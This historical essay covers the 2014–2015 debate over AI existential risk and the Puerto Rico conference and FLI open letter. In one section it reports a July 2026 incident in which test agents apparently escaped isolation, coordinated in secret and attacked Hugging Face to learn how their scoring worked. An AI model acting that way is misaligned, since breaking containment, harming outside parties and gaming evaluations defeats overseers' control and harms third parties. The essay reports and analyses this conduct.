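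In an early attack on the warnings, a writer and AGI enthusiast known as SU coined the term "Hawking fallacy" for any fearful reaction to AGI. SU expected that AGI would almost certainly be benevolent. Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014) covers the dispute.

Musk joined in on 3 August 2014, when he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reprinted a message in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

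On 24 October Musk spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where an audience member asked whether he planned to go into AI and whether it was close to ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) includes a transcript. Musk replied that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The headlines, including that of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, featured this comparison and omitted regulation, his only practical proposal.

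Musk had no record in AI research, but he knew something about what companies were doing. IBTimes UK reported that he had invested in Vicarious, a company working towards human-level vision, language and motor control with a single algorithm. At a Vanity Fair conference in early October, according to Genethique, he had said that nobody realised how far and how fast AI had advanced. His readers could not check what he had seen. In November a comment under his name appeared briefly on Edge, a website where scientists discuss ideas, with a warning that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. No disaster of that kind had happened by November 2024, when the ten years ended.

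Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December, when the BBC interviewed him about his new communication software. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In April he and his co-authors had called an explosive transition possible, but he now said it would happen once people built such a machine, because the machine would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. He gave no new evidence for this stronger claim.

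The BBC contrasted his view with that of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter was more optimistic, but he thought much the same outcomes were possible. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and bet that it would do good. But he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and said that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

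In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz reproduced his answer in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* (2015). Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which he thought should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected them to be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

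Gates knew the software industry well, but he did not say how he had reached his conclusion. He also predicted that day that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit or move a hospital patient, according to Design News (2015). He was right about the software but too hopeful about the robots. The Week noted that a few days earlier Horvitz, a leading AI scientist at Microsoft Research, had taken the opposite view to the company's founder, saying that he fundamentally did not believe AI posed any great risk.

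Tim Urban, who wrote the blog Wait But Why, probably explained the argument to more people than any of these men did. He published the first part of *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) on 22 January, and it had about 22,000 shares on social media when the second part appeared later that month. Urban claimed no expertise. He had read Bostrom, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others, and retold their ideas with jokes and drawings.

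The second part of Wait But Why (2015) tells the story of Turry, a machine that practises writing "We love our customers" on cards. A program compares each card with thousands of handwriting samples and rates it good or bad. Turry's goal is to write and test as many cards as it can and to keep improving. Its makers connect it to the internet for one hour so that it can study slang. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is turning the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself.

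The story moves Bostrom's paperclip factory into a small company and makes clear that a machine could kill people without hating them. It barely explains the disputed part, how a handwriting program becomes able to defeat humanity. Urban also treated the surveys loosely. He gave 2060 as the expert community's central estimate for superintelligence by adding 20 years to the median forecast of 2040 for human-level machines. The 20 years were his own guess, since the respondents had only given probabilities for the transition happening within two years and within thirty. He also cited a poll by the author James Barrat in which 42% of participants expected AGI by 2030 and only 2% said never. Barrat had polled people at a conference on AGI, who were strongly inclined to expect it.

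Muehlhauser, still at MIRI, mostly agreed with Urban but corrected him on some twenty points. He said that Urban should have used the forecasts of the most-cited AI authors, whose median was 2050; that nobody had emulated a flatworm's brain; and that the figure of 86% for the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions was Kurzweil's own. Muehlhauser also thought that Urban had made people worried about AI sound too optimistic, because many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. These estimates came from people who already knew one another, and Muehlhauser did not say how they had arrived at them.

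Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two posts early in 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine could threaten humanity without being evil, just as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without bearing them ill will. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He conceded that the field had made little progress in 40 years on learning and creativity, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to conclude that superhuman machines would never come or were certainly very far off.

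Altman suggested that anyone guessing the date start with the brain's 100 trillion synapses and neurons that fire about five times a second. That makes 500 trillion signals a second. If one signal counts as one calculation, the fastest supercomputer of the day, China's Tianhe-2, was already almost 70 times faster than the brain. By this measure hardware was already fast enough, and the date depended on progress in algorithms, which nobody knew how to forecast.

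Altman's second post went further than the other warnings by proposing what governments should do. He wanted companies to show their systems' capabilities periodically to a new agency. Beyond a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no outside connection, let third parties review parts of the code and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman machine would have to follow rules against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules in. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and, "especially", Dario Amodei, all from the small circle that had been discussing the subject for years.

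### Whether it was too early

Andrew Ng had the expertise in AI that the famous people warning about it lacked. He had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and served on the 2009 panel, and he now ran research at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview linked to in *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 27 February 2015), he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody had colonised the planet yet.

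Ng had two reasons. He thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. He told Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way. He also said that the danger was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively.

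Ng's timeline was unusually long even among his peers. He spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, while the median estimate from the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey was an even chance of human-level machines by 2050. When the interviewer asked about sentient machines in 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms instead of answering directly. The inference from translation is also weaker than it seems, because programs that learned less efficiently than people might still catch up if engineers gave them enough text and computing power.

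The claim that nobody could do useful work yet was harder to dismiss, and some of the people most interested in AI risk shared it. One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* wrote that safety research was probably mostly premature, because people were fundamental leaps away from understanding how to create strong AI. Muehlhauser himself conceded that almost nobody was working on machines that improve themselves without limit, because the problem was too far beyond current abilities.

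Muehlhauser still thought that waiting was a mistake, and explained why with a story about computer security. An expert called Bruce has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack, or the Earth will be destroyed. Bruce says this is impossible because Microsoft designed Windows to be cheap, flexible and compatible with other software, and nobody can add perfect security at the end. He succeeds only by adapting secure systems that a few other teams have spent decades working on. Muehlhauser suspected that most designs for general AI would, like Windows, be impossible to make safe after the fact. He later added a note that this view was contentious.

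Russell answered the comparison with Mars in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies were spending heavily to reach human-level AI, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This reply works against anyone who says that a laboratory may aim for AGI but should not yet study its dangers. It is weaker against Ng's practical complaint, because nobody in 2015 knew what a superintelligence would look like, whereas engineers know what people need to breathe.

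Bostrom argued for starting early because the control problem might itself take decades, but the need for an early start also depends on how long the technology will take. If solving the control problem takes five years and building the technology takes a hundred, Ng is right that the work can wait. Ng had a view only on how long the technology would take, while the people at MIRI were confident mainly that safety would take a long time.

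Ng later wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, that fears of killer AI were already doing harm by leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". He named no policy or sum. Musk had given $10 million for research on AI safety in January 2015, which was very little compared with what companies were spending on AI itself.

### Whether machines would have aims of their own

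Rodney Brooks was a roboticist who had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now ran Rethink Robotics. On 10 November 2014 he told worried readers to relax in his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He thought the fear came from misunderstanding both the recent progress in AI and how far anyone was from building a machine with intentions, benevolent or malevolent. He considered it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years.

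The blog post *Some AI items* (2014) highlights a passage in which Brooks explained that deep learning lets a machine tell whether a picture shows a cat, or which part of a jet engine is about to fail. He regarded this as one part of intelligence and thought that faster computers alone would not produce the rest. The Robot Report quoted him as saying in a later video that no AI system had any intentionality and that all of them were very narrow tools. That fairly described nearly every system in use in 2014.

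Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued that people want to survive and to dominate one another because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine would have them only if its builders put them in. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador later made the argument at length in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written for *Scientific American*. It is a good argument against the assumption, common in films, that any sufficiently clever machine will want power for its own sake.

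Others based their objections on consciousness. Ng said that most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentient machines. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014), an AI expert responded to Hawking and insisted that people would never be "silicon slaves".

Russell replied to these objections on Edge in November 2014. He wrote that the danger lay in the ability to make good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not in consciousness. He explained that if a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible.

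A small invented example shows how this happens. A system must divide 100 units of effort between output, x, and safety, y. If its objective is simply x, the best solution is x = 100 and y = 0. The system spends nothing on safety because its designers left safety out of the objective and every unit spent on it would reduce output, not because the system is hostile to safety. Giving safety a little weight does not necessarily help. With the objective x + 0.5y, each unit moved from output to safety still lowers the total by half a unit, so the best solution is the same.

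This argument shows that a machine need not be conscious or malicious to do harm. It does not address Brooks's factual claim, because the mathematics applies only to a system that optimises something over a wide range of actions. Muehlhauser openly acknowledged this limit. He wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was not trying to be useful to anyone. As far as he could tell, it followed a long list of rules about what to output in response to each command, and most AI programs of 2015 were similar.

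Muehlhauser expected this to change because the more independently a machine has to act, the more its makers need to give it goals instead of rules. Nobody can write down what a Predator drone should do for every combination of take-off point, destination and wind, so the operator gives it a destination and lets it work out the route. Builders could therefore meet LeCun's condition, that they would have to put the drives in, without intending to. A builder who wants a machine to finish a long task has a reason to make it persistent and resourceful, and Bostrom had argued that staying switched on would help a machine achieve almost any goal.

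### Present harms and other risks

In *The Myth of AI*, a conversation published by Edge in November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued that the whole discussion rested on a myth. Russell replied there. Lanier compared belief in a coming superintelligence to a religion and thought it served the interests of the large technology companies. His main example was automatic translation. The programs recombine the output of enormous numbers of human translators, who are not paid for this use and lose work to the result. Describing the product as an intelligent machine obscures the translators' contribution.

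Russell answered the charge of myth with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to treat an expert's dismissal as proof, but it is weak evidence that superintelligence is near, since experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that did come to nothing. Lanier's complaint about the translators was correct whether or not superintelligence was coming.

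Some writers let the distant danger draw attention away from present ones more than others did. Urban fits the complaint well, because he mentioned soaring unemployment and then wrote that existential risk was the only thing people should be obsessing over. Hawking and his co-authors, by contrast, discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before superintelligence, and Gates also began with jobs. Ng nevertheless grew more suspicious over time. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported that he named widespread unemployment as the worst case at a conference in San Francisco. Two years later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the loss of jobs.

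Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, one of his predecessors, made the most careful case for putting other risks first. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, they listed the problems they thought researchers should address: programming errors, cyberattacks on AI systems, machines that take instructions too literally, awkward handovers between machine and human control, and the effects of AI on jobs and wealth. They doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, arguing that computational complexity limits how efficiently any program can learn and reason, but they accepted that a system that redesigned itself might make significant jumps in ability.

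Dietterich and Horvitz called the problem of machines following instructions too literally the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the story in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. They imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone on the way. Bostrom's term for the same fault in how people give machines goals was "perverse instantiation", and his concern was a superintelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz expected to study the problem in ordinary products, where engineers could observe and correct it, while Bostrom feared a case in which there would be no second attempt.

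Horvitz also cared about the distant cases. He and his wife Mary paid for Stanford's hundred-year study, announced in December 2014, in which a panel is to report on AI and its effects every few years. In his outline for the study, he included the loss of control over AI systems, and asked how this might happen and what people could do to make it less likely. The study's first panel reported in 2016 that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, but hardly anyone on the worried side, apart from Musk, had claimed that the threat was imminent.

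### How far the two sides disagreed

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, brought some of the disputants together for a panel on 30 June 2015. Its president, Robert Atkinson, feared that talk of doom would turn the public and politicians against AI and lead to cuts in the field's funding. The other panellists were Russell, Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, and the roboticists Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin. Soares and Russell wanted more research into making AI safe and did not ask anyone to stop building it. Investment in AI kept growing in the following years, so the loss of funding that Atkinson feared did not happen.

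By then the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had challenged the common belief that only outsiders worried about AI risk. In *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, published in May 2015, he collected statements from researchers who took the danger seriously, among them Russell, Legg of DeepMind, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Because Alexander chose researchers who supported his argument, the list does not show how common their opinion was, but it does show that some serious AI researchers held it.

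Alexander also read the sceptics closely and found that they differed surprisingly little from the believers. In his summary, both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but the believers stressed the first point and the sceptics the second. This fits Horvitz well, and perhaps Dietterich, but it fits Ng badly, since he thought that such work could not be productive.

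Much of the antagonism in the debate came from the press. IBTimes UK wrongly told its readers that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". Rappler likened Hawking's warning to the *Terminator* films. Motherboard celebrated Brooks's essay as an "internet suplex", a wrestling throw. Ng and Brooks spent much of their effort arguing that machines would not turn evil, but Urban wrote that none of the people warning about AI were talking about that. Muehlhauser thanked Urban for saying so and complained that he had to clear up the same confusion even with AI scientists. The people issuing the warnings were partly to blame, because comparing the technology to a demon invited critics to reply that it isn't malevolent.

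Aside from the imagery of robots and demons, the two sides had three substantive disagreements. On timing, Ng and Brooks thought in terms of centuries, while Gates and Russell thought in terms of decades. Brooks and LeCun expected machines to remain tools unless someone deliberately made them otherwise, while Russell expected a capable enough system to behave harmfully in pursuing ordinary objectives. They also disagreed about whether anyone could do useful safety research before dangerous systems existed. Debate could not settle these questions because the answers depended on what engineers would build next.

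### The objections after the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to the objections about timing and aims. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could perform cyberattacks. Some of them broke out of the test and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

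Brooks's description of AI systems as very narrow tools does not fit these agents. In pursuing a task and a score, they took steps that nobody had requested and that harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. Russell had predicted something close to this from ordinary objectives. LeCun's argument holds up better. METR did not report any urge to dominate, and the agents' persistence may well have come from training them to complete tasks, which would mean that their builders had put it in, though not on purpose. But the agents harmed Hugging Face even though they meant it no harm.

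The attack came less than twelve years after Brooks's essay and Ng's interview. Both men had been speaking of malevolent machines or of a threat to humanity, and a break-in at one company is neither. Still, the attack is strong evidence against the belief that harm from machines acting on their own lay centuries away. It reveals very little about when AI might match people at everything or escape their control for good. The agents were pursuing a test score, METR found no plan that reached beyond the test, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents once it understood what had happened, on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

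## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of January 2015

Until the end of 2014, the public argument over AI risk took place mostly in headlines, interviews and blog posts, between people who seldom met. On the first weekend of 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, brought about 80 researchers, executives and scholars to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss it in private. The meeting led to a short open letter that thousands of people signed, including some who were dismissive of the warnings about superintelligence.

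### How FLI began

Tallinn and Tegmark, the best known of FLI's five founders, started it in March 2014 with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied developmental psychology at Boston University; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which Tegmark and Aguirre had helped to found. By 2013 the three wanted to do more about existential risk.

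They found their helpers in the rationalist community. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) traces how its alumni came to start FLI. Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a workshop in March 2013. That autumn Tallinn and Tegmark visited Citadel, a group house that several Boston rationalists had set up, and met Krakovna, who lived there. In 2014 she coordinated the volunteers who did much of the work of launching FLI and planning the conference. They came from the Boston community, universities and effective altruism groups.

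Krakovna guessed that FLI would probably not have taken the form it did without the rationalists, and that the January 2015 conference might not have happened. CFAR collected guesses like this to show its own influence, so they probably overstate it. The account of who did the work is easier to believe. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, a news report on the open letter, also describes FLI as volunteer-run.

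FLI introduced itself to the public in May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT. The speakers included Tallinn, the physicist Frank Wilczek, the geneticist Ting Wu and Andrew McAfee, who had co-written a bestseller on automation (Future of Life Institute, 2014). They discussed personal genetics as well as AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. FLI could evidently attract eminent scientists, but none of its founders had a reputation in AI research, so it needed people who did for the conference.

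### The design of the conference

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, nine of whom came from AI. They included all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and Horvitz and Selman. The other two from AI were Francesca Rossi, president of IJCAI, which runs the large conference of that name, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson completed the committee. Its membership gave the conference credibility, because AI researchers who received an invitation could see that leaders of their field were behind it. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support.

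FLI invited no journalists and held the meeting under what it called "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter and barred people from sharing anyone's talks or statements without permission. The stated aim was "candid and constructive discussions". This was a sensible precaution after a year of headlines about demons and killer robots. A Google employee could wonder aloud whether AI might become dangerous, and a sceptic could concede a point, without being reported in the press.

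Tegmark had another reason to prefer a working meeting to a public debate. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), a short essay for Edge, he wrote that the most interesting question about AI was what people do about it, rather than what they think. A public debate would have rewarded speakers for defending their opinions.

A critic quoted in the blog post *Stephen Hawking talking technology* called the conference "a genuinely secretive event" and complained that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not even told the press about it beforehand. Most speakers later posted their talks, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), but the discussions have no public record. Almost everything outsiders know about the mood of the meeting therefore comes from its organisers and from guests who were pleased with it.

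The programme had five three-hour sessions. After the overview, a typical session began with a few 20-minute talks and continued with a panel.

| Session | Speakers | Panellists included |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning: overview | Ryan Calo (law), Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Richard Sutton (building human-level AI), Stuart Russell (the long-term future) | None |
| Saturday afternoon: the economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
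| Sunday morning: how and when people might create human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
| Sunday afternoon: "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Monday morning: law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

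The order of the sessions mattered. By the time Bostrom and Musk spoke, the guests had spent a day and a half on jobs, law and engineering, subjects to which they could contribute without believing in superintelligence. The organisers also separated two questions that people usually argued about together. They asked the Sunday morning speakers to discuss only how and when human-level AI might come, and to leave the question of whether machines would have goals, and what they might do, until the afternoon. Someone who thought the technology was near could therefore agree with someone who feared it before they reached the question they disagreed on.

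Monday's session dealt with a near-term problem, the legal liability of companies that make self-driving cars. According to the programme, if these cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The session also covered the legal framework for military systems, on which FLI campaigned six months later. On Saturday and Sunday, the guests had more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach.

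Musk's appearance attracted the most attention afterwards. In the *Wired* article *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) found it remarkable that someone so famous was speaking at a conference on AI ethics, long a subject for obscure academics.

FLI organised the Puerto Rico meeting, and Musk spoke at it. *The Letter That Stopped Silicon Valley* (2025) wrongly says that Tegmark and Tallinn turned to FLI and began cultivating Musk's interest only after the meeting. Some web accounts date the meeting to January 2014, before FLI existed. Others credit it to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but the institute itself reported that its staff had attended a conference held by FLI.

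### Who came, and what they expected

FLI published short biographies of 77 participants in *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). By main employer, roughly 33 came from universities, 23 from companies and 18 from institutes concerned with existential risk, and three fit none of these groups. Eleven of the 23 from companies worked for Google, including DeepMind. These counts are approximate because many people had more than one role. For example, Huw Price counts as a Cambridge professor although he had co-founded CSER, and Tegmark counts under FLI although he taught at MIT.

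The list is not a perfect record of attendance either. It omits Horvitz and Norvig, who were on the committee, and the writer Sam Harris, who appears in the group photograph. Those missing from both the list and the photograph include Ng and Brooks, the best-known critics of the warnings, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, three leading figures in deep learning.

Several less prominent guests became important later. Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, co-founded OpenAI with Musk, Altman and others later that year. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley who blogged about AI and philanthropy, later led alignment research at OpenAI. Howie Lempel attended for GiveWell, where he was investigating global catastrophic risks for what became Open Philanthropy, later a major funder of AI safety. Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders at the conference, and CFAR says this eventually led to her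 job on the company's safety team.

The organisers asked the AI researchers present when there would be at least an even chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more, according to *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Most expected it before 2060, according to FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The median is close to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but FLI does not give the number of replies or the exact definition of human-level AI, so the agreement between the polls may be partly luck.

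The poll suggests that the guests did not expect a disaster soon. In the week of the open letter, *The future of artificial intelligence*, published by CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away. It supported the letter because preparing for such AI would take time.

### What the letter asked people to sign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it the same day. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute had written the first draft, which FLI had circulated at the conference. The letter is four paragraphs long.

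The letter's opening paragraph describes how AI researchers came to focus on systems that perceive and act, and lists recent successes such as speech recognition and self-driving cars. The letter then argues that once a technology is valuable, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvement. It says the benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty, so researchers should learn how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The third paragraph recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and the last repeats that such research is important and timely.

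A signer therefore agreed that AI was advancing, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that research on making it robust and beneficial was worth doing now. The letter did not commit anyone to do or fund that research. It proposed no laws or limits on what companies could build, and it gave no dates or probabilities. The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in it. An attached document of research priorities discussed the loss of control over very capable machines, but the letter offered it as a set of examples, so a signer did not have to endorse every item.

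The letter also named AAAI's 2008–09 panel as an earlier project with similar motives, without mentioning that the panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion. This was reassuring to a cautious AI researcher, since it made the new research look like an extension of something the profession had already approved.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures on the day of publication, about the same as the number of guests at the conference. The first signers included Russell, Horvitz, Dietterich, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind and both founders of Vicarious, alongside Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Hawking also signed, although he had not been in Puerto Rico. The total soon passed 1,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute later counted more than 5,000. FLI eventually reported over 8,000, a figure that does not separate AI researchers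 from other signatories.

The names are therefore more informative than the number of signatures. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all signed, as did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most deep-learning researchers used. AAAI's *AI Magazine* later carried *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the editor.

Readers who knew the letter only from the news could easily have misunderstood what it said. CIO reported that it addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a subject its four paragraphs never raise. Eight years later, *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023), in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, more accurately described the tone of the 2015 documents as "predominantly upbeat".

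### Why people who disagreed could sign it

The letter explains "robust and beneficial" in a single clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That requirement applies to a program that reads X-rays as much as to a superintelligence, so Dietterich could sign with software errors in mind, Brynjolfsson with jobs, and Bostrom with the control problem. LeCun believed that machines would have harmful drives only if their builders put them in, which is a good reason to want competent builders. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed even though he thought one-sided coverage of the dangers was damaging the field's reputation.

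The clause also leaves a difficult question open because it doesn't specify who "we" are. A company, its customers and the public may want different things from the same system. Someone eventually has to choose between them, but an engineer can sign the letter without doing so.

FLI also argued in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that people can support a modest amount of safety research without thinking that the risk is high, just as they insure their homes without expecting a fire. Some invented figures show when this argument holds. If the owner of a $300,000 house thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300, so an annual policy costing $200 is worth buying. For an owner who puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $3,000. Both should buy the policy, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten. If the price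 rises to $2,000, only the more worried owner should buy it.

The letter called for research on AI safety, which cost little and threatened nobody's work, so people could sign it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was. Stopping or slowing AI development would have cost far more. Support for such a demand would have depended on people's estimates of the risk, and the same group could hardly have agreed on it.

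Unlike insurance, which pays out after any fire, research may turn out to be useless. This was Ng's practical objection to starting early. The letter simply asserted in its last line that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". This was its most disputable claim, at least as applied to superintelligence, though hardly anyone would have denied it for self-driving cars and medical software. FLI later described Ng as caring about AI safety but giving priority to short-term problems because he expected the long-term ones to come much later. If "AI safety" is broad enough to include both Ng's and Yudkowsky's concerns, a signature is very weak evidence of what the signer feared.

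### Whether it was the turning point

Soares, by then head of MIRI, wrote in *An Astounding Year* in July 2015 that as far as he could tell "the turning point occurred in January 2015". He recalled that he arrived in Puerto Rico ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but that those present quickly agreed that many challenges lay ahead. He expected some people to look back on the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field. Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed the letter.

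Conn and Soares both had reasons to tell the story this way. Conn was writing FLI's newsletter, and Soares published his post the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser. Their evidence is also weaker than it sounds. A consensus that "many challenges lie ahead" is much weaker than agreement that superintelligence is a serious risk, the claim Soares had expected to defend. Conn compares how many researchers had been thinking about safety with how many people at one meeting signed a letter. The comparison does not show that many researchers had changed their minds, because someone can sign a four-paragraph letter in a minute without thinking about it again.

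The choice of guests makes the agreement less surprising. They came by invitation, and almost a quarter of those on the list worked for existential-risk institutes. At least six of the eleven committee members had already taken up the subject. Russell and Tegmark had written the newspaper article with Hawking; Hassabis and Legg had discussed Bostrom's book with him; and Horvitz and Selman had run the 2009 panel. According to FLI, the audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the belief that only people ignorant of AI worried about it, which suggests that the audience was not hostile to the concern. LeCun and Hinton were among those who signed the letter without attending, so the choice of guests cannot explain their signatures, but the letter's mild wording can.

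Interest in AI and its dangers had also been growing before the San Juan conference. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) pointed to the billions of dollars that large corporations invested in the technology that year. CRASSH attributed the letter's timing to progress in deep learning, which had made effects on society that once seemed remote look pressing. Bostrom's book, Hawking's and Musk's warnings and the announcement of Stanford's hundred-year study also date from 2014. Soares himself traced much of the momentum to earlier summits, blogs and research.

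One of the signs of change he mentioned, AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics, supports this doubt. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised it for the AAAI conference later in January 2015. Such a workshop takes months to arrange, so Walsh must have started before the guests met in Puerto Rico. The sessions that the machine-learning conference NIPS and IJCAI planned for later in the year are better evidence of the meeting's influence, though they too might have happened without it.

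The conference probably had some specific effects. Musk promised FLI $10 million for research directly after the meeting. Existing contacts became working relationships. By July, Russell and Selman had become research advisers to MIRI, and its staff were in continuing conversations with DeepMind and Vicarious. The letter also made it easy for a young researcher to show a doubtful supervisor that the president of AAAI, as well as Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, thought such research worthwhile.

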